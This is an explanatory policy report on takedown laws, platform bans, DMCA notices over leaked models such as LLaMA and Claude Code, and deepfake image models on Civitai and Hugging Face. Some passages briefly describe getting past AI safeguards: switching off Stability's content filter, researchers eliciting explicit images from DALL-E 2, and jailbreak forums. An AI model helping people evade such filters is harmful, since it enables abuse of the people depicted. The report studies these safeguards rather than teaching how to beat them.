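The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform duties. Its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline, and the agency opened a complaints website on the first day, according to the FTC (2026). The FTC then sent warning letters to sites that turn ordinary photographs into forged nudes, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In September the FTC was still inviting complaints about missed deadlines in *How to report a platform that doesn't take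 down your intimate images* (2026), and there seems to have been no fine or lawsuit against a platform under the new duties by then.

The warning letters also show a limit of the Take It Down Act, which regulates pictures but not the software that makes them. That software can replace a removed picture within seconds. The FTC told the sites that they appeared to have no process for requesting the removal of pictures. A site might fix that by adding a request form and continue to produce forgeries, unless another law, such as one of the newer bans on nudification tools, prohibited it.

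Free-speech groups, including EFF, opposed the platform rules before Congress passed them. They feared that people would use fast takedown against lawful pictures, such as news photographs or satire, and that platforms would have too little time to check. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, unlike US copyright law, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith. A platform gains by keeping a disputed picture only if

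value of keeping the picture > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

If the picture is worth a dollar to the platform, removing it is cheaper than keeping it once the chance of paying the full penalty exceeds about 1 in 53,000.

NetzDG created a similar imbalance, yet Twitter left up about 89% of what people reported, so companies don't always act on such an imbalance. They may care about their users or doubt that the government will fine them. Supporters of the Act can also argue that an hour's delay may harm a victim far more than a wrongful removal harms someone who posted a nude picture. This argument is persuasive for genuine requests, but the number of false ones will be hard to establish because the Act, unlike the DSA, doesn't make platforms publish how many requests they receive or refuse.

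### When the item is a weights file

Fast takedown depends on a reviewer being able to recognise a violation by looking at the item. With intimate images, a reviewer can see that a person is naked but not whether they agreed to publication, so the Act relies on a signed statement. That is reasonable because people know whether they consented. Someone who reports an AI model has no comparable knowledge of what the model can do, so a signed statement would not replace testing it.

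| Duty | What a reviewer needs for a post | What a reviewer would need for a weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Removal within 24 or 48 hours | The post, and sometimes a statement about consent | A computer that can run the model, and tests designed for the suspected harm |
| Removal of identical copies | A matching hash | A matching hash for unchanged files, but a separate test of each derivative |
| A statement of reasons | The rule and the offending words or image | The test's method and results, perhaps without the harmful outputs |
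| Review by an outside body | A copy of the post | The file, the hardware, the test records and expert staff |
| Assessment of systemic risk | Data on how content spreads on the service | Evidence of who downloads models and what they do with them elsewhere |

Some outputs, such as child abuse images, would be illegal to keep or send, so a hub could not attach them to its statement of reasons. Outside review would be even harder, and Appeals Centre Europe already takes 65 days on average to decide cases about ordinary posts and accounts.

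The systemic-risk duty transfers best to model hubs. A hub could look for warning signs across many uploads, verify the people behind risky ones and change what its search page recommends, without proving that a particular file is illegal. But a model hub is unlikely to have enough users for that duty to apply. The DSA also exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets from its rules on appeals and outside dispute bodies. A hub as small as Civitai was when Gorwa and Veale studied it could therefore remove a dangerous model and give the uploader little more than a statement of reasons.

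## Bans on communities at Reddit, Parler and Kiwi Farms

The German, European and American takedown laws mostly deal with one post, picture or account at a time. A platform can also close a whole forum, and the companies that keep websites running can cut off a whole site. Both are forms of deplatforming, which means denying people a service they have used to publish or meet. Since 2015, researchers have studied where members of several banned communities went.

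The bans usually improved the original platform and shrank the banned community. They rarely stopped committed members from meeting somewhere else.

### Reddit after the bans of 2015 and 2020

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, which volunteers run. In June 2015 the company banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers where members ridiculed pictures of overweight people. In August it banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers.

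Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, compared about 25,000 people who had posted in r/fatpeoplehate or r/CoonTown with an equal number of other Reddit users. They matched the two groups on account age, how much they posted and the votes their comments received. To measure hate speech, they listed words typical of the banned forums and kept the ones that people mostly used hatefully. After the bans, use of these words fell by 91% among former r/fatpeoplehate members who stayed on Reddit and by 81% among those from r/CoonTown, relative to the matched users. About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stopped posting on Reddit, twice the rate in the comparison group. Members set up replacement forums, but Reddit banned these or they died out within weeks. The subreddits that former members moved into saw no significant rise in hate speech.

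The 91% fall includes what people had written in the banned forum itself, so someone who used slurs only there would show a fall to zero without changing how they behaved anywhere else. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) makes this criticism and avoids the problem by leaving out the banned forums and examining comments on the rest of Reddit. It studies Reddit's June 2020 ban, which removed about 2,000 forums at once but let their users stay. Former members used about 20% fewer slurs on the rest of the site, and the fall remained when the researchers compared them with other people in the same discussions. The most active members also commented about 10% more. The fall in slurs came from users of right-wing forums and the extra comments from users of left-wing ones, so the averages describe neither group well.

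The 20% fall is better evidence than the 91% fall that people changed their behaviour. Reddit also achieved the smaller fall without driving its users away, which matters to a company that sells advertising. Neither study tracked people on other websites, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledged that the 2015 bans may have moved the hate speech elsewhere.

### Communities that built their own sites

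*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) tracks two communities that left Reddit. The forum r/The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who believed their looks doomed them to rejection by women. Leaders of each community set up a website and urged members to move there. The moderators of r/The_Donald had their website ready in 2019, months before Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020.

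The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move and estimated how far activity dropped below its earlier trend. For r/The_Donald, daily posts fell by 55% of their previous average, active users by 65% and newcomers by 30%. For r/Incels, daily posts fell by 73%. These are estimates of the drop at the time of the move. Totals for the full periods give a different impression:

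| Community | Users, 120 days before | Users, 120 days after | Posts and comments before | Posts and comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The incel community lost seven-eighths of its users but produced more posts than before. The people who moved had already been the heaviest posters. The bans do not seem to have made them more active, since people whose usernames appeared on both sites typically posted less after the move, by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels.

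Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the common worry that a banned community becomes more extreme once it is on its own, and found this in one of two cases. Among posts that mentioned a community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points for r/The_Donald, a 42% increase, and did not change significantly for r/Incels.

### The site that took them in

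Other banned Reddit users went to Voat, a near-copy of Reddit that promised very little moderation. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) counted posts and comments in the matching Voat forums for 90 days before and after each ban. Voat's FatPeopleHate forum went from 180 posts and comments before the ban to 46,750 after it. Its version of GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy theory forum that Reddit banned in 2018, went from 3,727 to 36,051.

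These look like mass migrations mainly because the starting figures were so small. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted 1.2 million posts on r/fatpeoplehate in the 160 days of 2015 before its ban, which puts activity on Voat's version at about 7% of the old rate. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different datasets and Ahmed did not trace individual users. But *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* compared the same people on both sites and also found them generally less active on Voat.

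Reddit's bans also harmed Voat's existing users. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six of Voat's ordinary forums, on subjects such as gaming and technology. The number of active users there peaked at 11,267 just after the 2015 ban and then settled at 2,000 to 3,000. Toxicity doubled over the years of the bans. In most months fewer than 5% of newcomers became well connected, so they changed the forums through their numbers. The study counted everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, so some may have had nothing to do with Reddit. Voat closed in December 2020.

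### Removing accounts from Twitter

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter banned Trump's account and more than 70,000 accounts that spread false information. A study in *Nature* by Stefan McCabe, David Lazer and others followed about 550,000 Twitter users matched to American voter records. Danelski (2024) reports in *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* that followers of the banned accounts shared more links to misinformation sites than the average user in the study before the bans, and fewer than average afterwards. The study included about 600 "super sharers", the top 0.1%, and more than half of them dropped out of that group. Some conspiracy theorists left Twitter without being banned.

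This is good evidence that removing accounts can reduce what other people share. It is harder to know how much of the fall the ban caused, because the attack itself probably changed what many people wanted to post that week. Other right-wing influencers and commentators may also have partly filled the gap. According to *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, they later accounted for a larger share of content, and their tweets spread further.

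A ban can also reduce attention outside the platform. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examines 165 bans of 101 influencers. Google searches for the influencers and views of their Wikipedia pages fell after the bans. An influencer needs a large audience, and most followers will not search for someone who no longer appears in their feeds.

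### Parler loses its host

Parler was a social network popular with the American far right and had about 2.3 million daily users. After the Capitol attack, Apple and Google removed its app from their stores, and on 11 January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler came back on 25 February with a different host.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi et al., 2023) used data from 112,705 Americans who let the research company Nielsen record which sites and apps they visited. The data included people who only read, whom most studies of deplatforming miss. The study compared how habits changed during the shutdown among 344 active Parler users and 652 similar people who used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble. The difference between the two changes is its estimate of the shutdown's effect.

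Parler users became more likely to visit another fringe network on any given day, by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Overall use of fringe networks, including Parler, did not change significantly. With a sample of 344, the study could have missed a modest fall, and the six weeks of the shutdown were exceptionally tense in American politics. Still, most of the lost activity evidently moved to sites that were already running and whose operators welcomed it.

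People who lose their account on a large platform also have more reason to stay on a small one. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compares users of Gettr, another fringe network, who had been banned from Twitter with similar Gettr users who had not. The groups differed mainly in how active they were on Gettr and how long they stayed.

Parler later tightened its own rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that posts then became less toxic, though users shared more links to questionable sources. Keeping a fringe site open with light moderation may do more good than shutting it down if its users then move to a rival with no rules, but the Parler studies did not test this directly.

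### The attempt to shut down Kiwi Farms

Amazon acted almost alone when it cut off Parler's servers. A much broader group of companies tried to shut down Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members choose individuals, many of them transgender or autistic, to mock and harass. Some of the forum's targets have killed themselves.

In August 2022 a member of Kiwi Farms falsely told police in Ontario that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign on Twitter to make Cloudflare drop the forum as a customer. Cloudflare protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, and a site as widely hated as Kiwi Farms cannot easily stay online without it.

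Cloudflare at first refused, saying that it should not police content and would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion. Three days later, on 3 September, it dropped the forum, citing an immediate threat to life and saying that the legal process was too slow. A Russian competitor took over and gave up within two days, and another company lasted until mid-September. In October several of the world's largest network operators blocked the forum's traffic. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, call this probably the most extensive industry effort ever made against a website. They had been collecting the forum's posts for years and had about 10 million, so they could compare activity before and after.

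Kiwi Farms went completely offline for about a week in September 2022 and another in October. Each time, members gathered on Telegram and returned once the forum was working again. The owner built his own protection software and moved the site to a hosting company he had founded. By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen to about half their earlier levels.

Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members, who had written 80% of the posts. Both figures overstate the shutdown's effect because the researchers counted everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of those people must have lost interest long before Cloudflare acted. The comparison between the two groups is more useful than either number, though heavy posters would probably have been more likely to stay anyway.

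The campaign also brought Kiwi Farms publicity. Searches for its name rose sevenfold when Cloudflare dropped it, and visits briefly doubled. Nearly 1,500 new users posted in the following months. For the first two weeks, their posts scored about twice as high for toxicity as before.

The campaign against Kiwi Farms aimed to reduce harassment, but nobody measured whether the forum's members harassed fewer people afterwards. Vu and colleagues found no police or complaint data that would show whether they did.

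Almost 3,900 people tweeted in support of the campaign, but within a few weeks the daily number of tweets fell from nearly 900 to under 100. The activist declared the forum dead and moved on, but the forum's owner kept working. Activity returned to its old level at some point in 2023, before further disruption pushed the forum mainly onto the dark web, which requires special software to reach. Even there it depended on outside companies. A Greek firm that certifies dark-web sites announced in May 2023 that it would withdraw the forum's certificates, then received threats and one polite message, and postponed the decision. Vu and colleagues conclude that action against one provider after another is unlikely to work unless someone can also stop the people who maintain the site, for example through arrest or a court order.

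### When another site still has it

*Robust Content Moderation* (Kominers and Shapiro, 2024) offers a theoretical reason for this pattern. In its model, a sender posts a message, a moderator decides what gets through, and a receiver acts on what arrives. The moderator can block the message, label it or even secretly change it, but cannot control what the sender tries next or what the receiver does. Kominers and Shapiro ask which changes the moderator can guarantee no matter how the sender and receiver respond.

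They prove that the moderator can do so only by removing information. A policy removes information if the receiver can't use what gets through to work out what the original message would have revealed. Labeling a post "false" doesn't remove information, because a reader who distrusts the platform can ignore the label and believe the post.

Their main example is a set of instructions for building a bomb. Suppose a platform deletes correct instructions but allows incorrect ones. A sender can then post the steps in reverse, and a reader who knows the trick can put them back in order. To reliably keep the instructions from a reader, the platform has to remove every form that carries the same information, from every sender the reader could turn to. It cannot stop a determined reader if the instructions are still on another platform that it has no power over. If the same knowledge helps people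 make fertiliser, a policy that reliably prevents the bomb will also prevent some fertiliser production.

The result concerns guarantees, so it does not predict how many people will switch. On Reddit, most people evidently did not. Kominers and Shapiro also treat rules about expression separately. A platform that wants to keep insults off its pages succeeds once they are gone, even if people can read them elsewhere. Much of the harm that r/fatpeoplehate did was of this kind, and the ban did reduce it on Reddit. Bomb instructions do harm when somebody acts on them, regardless of which site they came from. A dangerous AI model is much more like the instructions than the insults, and a second hub that hosts a copy is equivalent to the second platform.

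### Reducing exposure and denying access

A ban on a community can aim to reduce casual exposure, so that fewer people come across the material or drift into the group, or to deny access to people who are determined to have it. The bans on Reddit and Twitter did fairly well at reducing casual exposure. The number of newcomers fell sharply when r/The_Donald and r/Incels moved, and groups need newcomers to grow. None of these bans denied determined people access for long. Jailbreak users will probably also regain access after Reddit's 2025 ban on one of their forums, as will people who move image models from one hub to another.

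For most posts the first aim is the important one, but for a tool it can be enough that one capable person gets a copy. Suppose that n people want a banned model and that each has a chance p of finding it elsewhere, independently of the others. Then:

expected number who get it = n × p

chance that at least one gets it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 people look for a banned model and the ban leaves each with only a 5% chance of getting it, the number who get it falls from 100 to about five. That would be an excellent result for a hateful video, but the chance that at least one person gets the model is still 99.4%. With only ten people, that chance would be about 40%, so a ban is more useful against a model that few people both want and know how to use. These figures are invented and assume that people search independently. Real searchers share links, which raises the chance that at least one of them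 gets the model.

Reducing casual access still matters for models whose harm is spread across many unskilled users. For example, if fewer schoolchildren can make fake nude pictures of classmates, there should be fewer victims.

Forums are also easier to disrupt than downloaded models. People go to a forum for company, so each member who leaves makes it less attractive to the others. Somebody also has to keep it online, and Kiwi Farms survived because its owner was willing to do so for months. A downloaded model works without other users or a host, and anyone who has it can set up a simple website that lets people use it who would never have searched for the weights.

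## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and the use of copyright notices

In early 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked, and Meta tried to have copies taken offline. This was the first large test of whether a developer can recall model weights once strangers have them. Meta used copyright notices, which let an owner get a file removed quickly without going to court. The notices got some copies taken down but could not remove those on people's own computers. Within five months, Meta was giving away a better model.

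### One week of controlled access

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could request the weights under a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta said it would approve requests case by case.

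On Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent is a peer-to-peer system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. No company stores the file, so there is no host to send a notice to. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page.

Controlled access of this kind depends on every recipient keeping the file private. Even if each recipient is unlikely to leak it, a leak becomes likely when there are many recipients, just as someone is likely to find a banned model when many people search for it. If 1,000 people each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the file, the chance that nobody would leak it would be less than 1%, so careful vetting may not be enough to prevent a leak.

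Users also put copies on ordinary hosts, including GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, a contractor for Meta alleged that one repository (a project's folder of files) hosted LLaMA or helped people download it (Meta, 2023). GitHub disabled that repository and all those linked to it as copies, 403 in all.

By then the leak was 17 days old and people were already building on the model. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. On 13 March a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that it had trained to follow instructions for less than $600. Later that month, researchers at several American universities released another derivative, Vicuna. LLaMA's licence did not let them pass on Meta's weights, so they published only a difference:

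published file = Vicuna's weights − LLaMA's weights

Vicuna was released as a file of differences from LLaMA's weights, so only people who had LLaMA could reconstruct it. This would have been a sensible safeguard if only approved researchers had LLaMA, but after the leak, anyone who could use BitTorrent could get both models. Removing every complete copy of LLaMA from GitHub and Hugging Face would not have removed the difference files.

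### The senators' letter and Llama 2

The Verge Today reported a researcher's forecast that the leak would bring a wave of spam and phishing. Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had similar worries. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2023) on 6 June, they listed fraud, malware and harassment among the possible harms. They asked Meta how it had assessed the risk before the release and what it had done to prevent abuse. They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal and wrote that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

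Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2, a stronger successor, and let almost anyone download the weights, even for commercial use. In July 2026, Meta joined Amazon, Microsoft and others in urging the US government not to ban open-weight models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

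The release of Llama 2 makes the harm from the leak very hard to measure. By the summer of 2023, a spammer who wanted a Meta model could use the official one, and there seems to be no reliable count of crimes committed with leaked copies before then. The senators may have been right about Meta's vetting even if the forecasts of harm were exaggerated. The leak is also an incomplete test of whether leaked weights can be recalled, because Meta had little reason to keep trying to remove copies of an old model after releasing a better one.

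### How a copyright notice works

Section 512 belongs to the same 1998 act as the ban on DVD decryption tools, but it covers copies of a work, whereas that ban covers tools for unlocking one. Without section 512, a host might have to pay damages when its users infringe copyright. The section protects the host from such claims if it meets certain conditions, chiefly removing material promptly when the owner complains. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure:

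1. The copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends the host a notice. It identifies the work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody with the right to do so authorised the use.
2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the uploader.
3. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice.
4. The host restores the item after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender of the first notice reports that it has sued the uploader.

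A judge reviews the copyright owner's claim only if somebody sues. Loren (2011) pointed out that the procedure includes no neutral assessment of the claim and gives hosts a reason to comply automatically. A host may refuse, but it risks paying damages if the owner is right.

The two sides also take different risks. The sender of a notice swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the owner. To contest a removal, the uploader must swear that they believe in good faith it was a mistake, give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the authority of a US federal court. Someone who had uploaded LLaMA anonymously would therefore have had to give Meta the information it needed to sue, as would a developer whose harmless project GitHub had disabled by mistake.

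Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that something infringes copyright can owe the uploader or the host damages and legal fees, but a careless sender owes nothing if they sincerely believe the claim.

### Whether anyone owns a set of weights

Meta identified the copyrighted work in its notice only as LLaMA, with a link to the announcement, and did not specify whether it was claiming the weights, the code that came with them, or both. Human-written code is clearly copyrightable, but weights may not be.

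US copyright protects original expression by a human author. LLaMA's weights are billions of numbers that training software, not anyone at Meta, adjusted until the model got better at predicting text. Training is expensive, but the US Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone doesn't qualify a work for copyright. Courts have also refused to protect works that AI makes without a human author. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, discusses the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the Supreme Court declined to review.

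A developer could answer that its staff chose the training data, the model's design and the training settings, and that a photographer also relies on a machine to record the picture. But the staff made those choices mainly to make the model work well, and copyright doesn't protect methods or functions. The law is unsettled, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

Meta also had its licence, but a licence binds only the people who accept it, and someone who got LLaMA through 4chan had not accepted it. Copyright applies to everyone, so it was the more useful claim.

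In practice, the doubt about ownership barely affects takedowns. A host has little reason to investigate an unsettled legal question on behalf of an anonymous uploader, and someone who sends a notice based on an untested legal theory they sincerely believe isn't knowingly making a false claim. The doubt would matter if an uploader challenged a takedown in court, but few people would pay for a lawsuit to keep a copy of a free file online.

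### Only the owner can complain

A member of the public who thinks a model is dangerous can't send a section 512 notice about it, and neither can a government agency, even with test results that prove the danger. The Copyright Office gives the example of a person in a photograph that somebody else took. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so the person in the picture has to rely on another law. Someone whose face an image model has learned to reproduce is in much the same position.

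In its notice about LLaMA, Meta objected that nobody had its permission to distribute the model. It did not mention any risk to the public. Meta could remove its objection at any time by giving permission, as it did with Llama 2.

Microsoft had a better safety reason than Meta for recalling a model. In April 2024 its researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. But Microsoft had offered the model as open source, and open-source licences normally let people share copies. A copyright notice would therefore have been harder to justify than Meta's, although the public had more reason to care whether the copies were removed.

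Owners can also choose not to demand a leaked model's removal. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a compressed Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and, on the page hosting the file, suggested only that the uploader might consider giving the company credit.

### How often notices are wrong

For the most thorough study of mistaken notices, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew on an archive of more than 108 million removal requests from six months of 2013. They and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 by hand. Of these, 28.4% raised a substantive question, such as whether the request properly identified the work or whether the use might be fair. About one in 25 targeted material unrelated to the work in the complaint, as when a request meant to remove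 a song by the singer Usher pointed to a film called *House of Usher*. That rate implies about 4.5 million such requests across the whole archive.

Some of the 28.4% of requests that were questionable would presumably have held up in court. But the true share of bad requests could also be higher than the study found, because in 26% of cases the material was gone by the time the reviewers looked, and they generally gave the sender the benefit of the doubt.

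Almost all the requests went to Google, mostly about its search results, and automated systems seem to have produced every request in the sample. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticizes news reports for applying the result to all takedown requests, and objects that Google helped pay for the research. Urban and colleagues had disclosed the funding and warned against extending their figures to other services. The figures are weak evidence about the notices a model hub would receive, though they are good evidence about bulk notices to a search engine.

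People also make mistakes in their requests. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of that sample, and without those requests the share was 36.8%. None of the samples contained a counter-notice, and the companies the researchers interviewed said users rarely sent one.

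More recently, Reddit reported receiving copyright complaints about 425,471 items in the second half of 2025 and removing 217,787 of them, or 51%, according to TorrentFreak's *Reddit Reports Resurgence in User Bans over Copyright Infringement*. The complaints about the other 49% were not all bad. In an earlier report, Reddit explained that when it took no action on a reported item, this was mostly because it had already removed the item or because it found no infringement. In 2022, Reddit had removed close to 80% of a much larger number of items, as TorrentFreak reported at the time.

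Reddit refused a copyright complaint from an app developer who wanted a screenshot of the app's source code removed. A user had posted the screenshot to warn people that the app was sharing their data without permission, and Reddit judged this to be fair use. A safety researcher who publishes part of a leaked AI system to expose a flaw might similarly need a host to consider fair use before removing the material.

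AI has also made notices easier to produce. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes one company that sent 838 unusable reports in six months. The company used AI to generate complaints about material that Automattic's blogging service, WordPress.com, did not host. Automattic suspects that the company's clients pay it for each report, valid or not.

### The Claude Code notice

At the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak contained about 512,000 lines of code and no model weights. Competitors could learn from it how the software assembles the instructions and context it sends to Anthropic's models. Users quickly copied the code to GitHub.

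Anthropic's notice listed one repository and nearly 100 copies by name, and alleged that all or most of the linked copies infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* explains that many of these were copies of Anthropic's official public repository, which the company shares so that people can report and fix bugs. One developer lost a copy that contained no leaked code, only a small edit he had proposed, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

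Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to the one repository and 96 copies, and GitHub was able to restore the other 8,000 or so. Correcting the mistake this quickly took a public outcry and a company willing to back down. Under the ordinary procedure, each developer would have had to send a counter-notice and wait at least ten business days.

GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of error in 2014, when its *A Better DMCA Process* announced that owners would have to investigate and name each copy, because copies can differ greatly from the original. By the time of the LLaMA leak, GitHub was making an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the sender alleged that most of them infringed. It applied the same exception to an earlier notice from Anthropic (2025), which took down 438 repositories. The exception is useful because people can copy a leaked file faster than a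 lawyer can list the copies. But whether GitHub disables 97 projects or 8,100 can then depend on one sentence in a form. According to Jenkins's figures, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, an average of about 18 per notice.

A model hub that treated derivatives this way could remove a large family of models because of one complaint about the parent model. Many of the removed models would be harmless, and their makers might have had the owner's permission.

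Even after the correction, Anthropic could not contain the leaked code. Overnight, a developer in South Korea used OpenAI's coding assistant to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language. The rewrite became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history and was still online at the end of April. Jenkins thinks the rewrite may well count as a derivative work, but asks whether Anthropic has copyright in the original, since Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code.

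A developer can train a new model on an old model's outputs without copying any of its weights. If the old model's owner wanted the new one removed, they would have to argue about how the developer trained it, which a host can't check by comparing the two files.

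## Image models for sexual deepfakes on Civitai and Hugging Face

If a stranger trains an image model to reproduce a woman's face, she usually can't send a copyright notice about it, as Meta did about LLaMA. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies.

Users soon re-uploaded thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face also runs image-editing tools on its own servers, where it has much more control than it has over a downloaded file. In the summer of 2026, researchers found that it was using little of that control.

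### How the supply grew

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, trace the problem to two releases in 2022. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which made realistic pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers, removed sexual images from the training data, and filtered requests and results. Researchers still got it to produce some explicit pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on any scale to make sexual images of particular individuals.

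In August, Stability AI released a comparable model with open weights. It came with a licence and a filter for sexual content, but the company could not enforce the licence against people running their own copies, who could also switch the filter off. Within months, other developers had published software for training such a model to generate a particular person's face from a few photographs. Most victims of sexual deepfakes had been celebrities until then, but the software made it possible to target anyone with pictures online.

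People usually share these models as adapters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women.

Those figures come from the information attached to each model. Many of the descriptions indicated a sexual purpose, but the download counts don't show what people made with the models.

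### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and banned models of real people the following month. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors.

A payment processor can act faster than a court or regulator because it can stop handling a site's payments without testing a model or proving that anyone broke the law. A hub as small as Civitai could hardly ignore that threat. But neither the hub's users nor the people shown in deepfakes chose payment processors to make rules for them, and an uploader who loses a harmless model can't appeal to a card company.

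The ban also spared Civitai's moderators from having to judge what a model is for, which they were badly placed to do. A model that produces innocent pictures of an actress can often produce sexual ones too, so a rule against only sexual deepfakes would require that judgement. Moderators enforcing the ban need only recognise that the person is real, which the model's title often shows. However, the ban leads to over-removal, because it also covers parody and models that people have made of themselves.

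Users responded by re-uploading more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about one in seven of the models that had been available, going by Hawkins and colleagues' count. This share is a rough estimate because the two counts used different methods. Other copies probably survived elsewhere.

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's explicit consent. But when Transformer sent the company links to specific models in July 2025 for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed only some of them.

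Someone determined to find a model of a particular celebrity therefore still had a good chance. The ban did more to limit casual access, because people browsing Civitai for something else would no longer come across these models, and newcomers could no longer expect to find a model of almost any famous woman in one place.

### Counting harmful models on eight hubs

The widest survey of such models is *Monet*, which Zihao Wang, Jiacen Xu and Zilong Lin published in September 2026. It covers eight hubs from October 2022 to May 2026 and includes only text-to-image models.

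The researchers counted a use as harmful if the rules of any of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it. They drew 99 search terms from those rules, and the searches returned 42,906 candidate models. A language model then classified each candidate from its title, tags, description and sample pictures. It labeled 28,948 as text-to-image models and 23,947 of those as advertised for at least one harmful use. Two people checked a sample of 500 and found that about 12% of the harmful labels were wrong and that the language model had missed about 6% of the labels it should have given.

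Many of the 23,947 models have nothing to do with deepfakes. Nearly 38% infringe intellectual property, typically by drawing company-owned characters. The largest group, with 17,499 models, advertises sexualised poses and props, which neither Civitai nor Hugging Face restricts, according to the study's comparison of their policies. Far fewer models imitate real people (935) or advertise minors in sexual contexts (1,105), the categories that most people would want a hub to remove.

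Civitai's ban must explain part of the difference between the earlier 35,000 and the 935, but the figures don't show that it nearly emptied the market. The researchers searched for words that suggest a prohibited use, so they may have missed models listed under only a woman's name. They describe their total as a lower bound for the same reason.

They also tested whether the models worked as described. They gave 34 harmful requests to 170 of the models and to 18 general-purpose models that these were built from, and had another AI model score each picture from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07, and the specialised ones averaged slightly higher, at 3.42, on requests in their own speciality. A hub that deleted every specialised model but kept the general ones would still distribute much of the same capability.

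Most private individuals don't appear in a general model's training data, so the model can't generate images of them from a name. Removing an adapter trained on such a person's face may therefore protect them in a way that the average scores don't capture.

Usage is very uneven. The models average about 8,800 downloads each, but one has 19 million, roughly 9% of the total. A hub with few staff could cover a large share of downloads by reviewing the most popular models first.

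### Did the developers leave Civitai?

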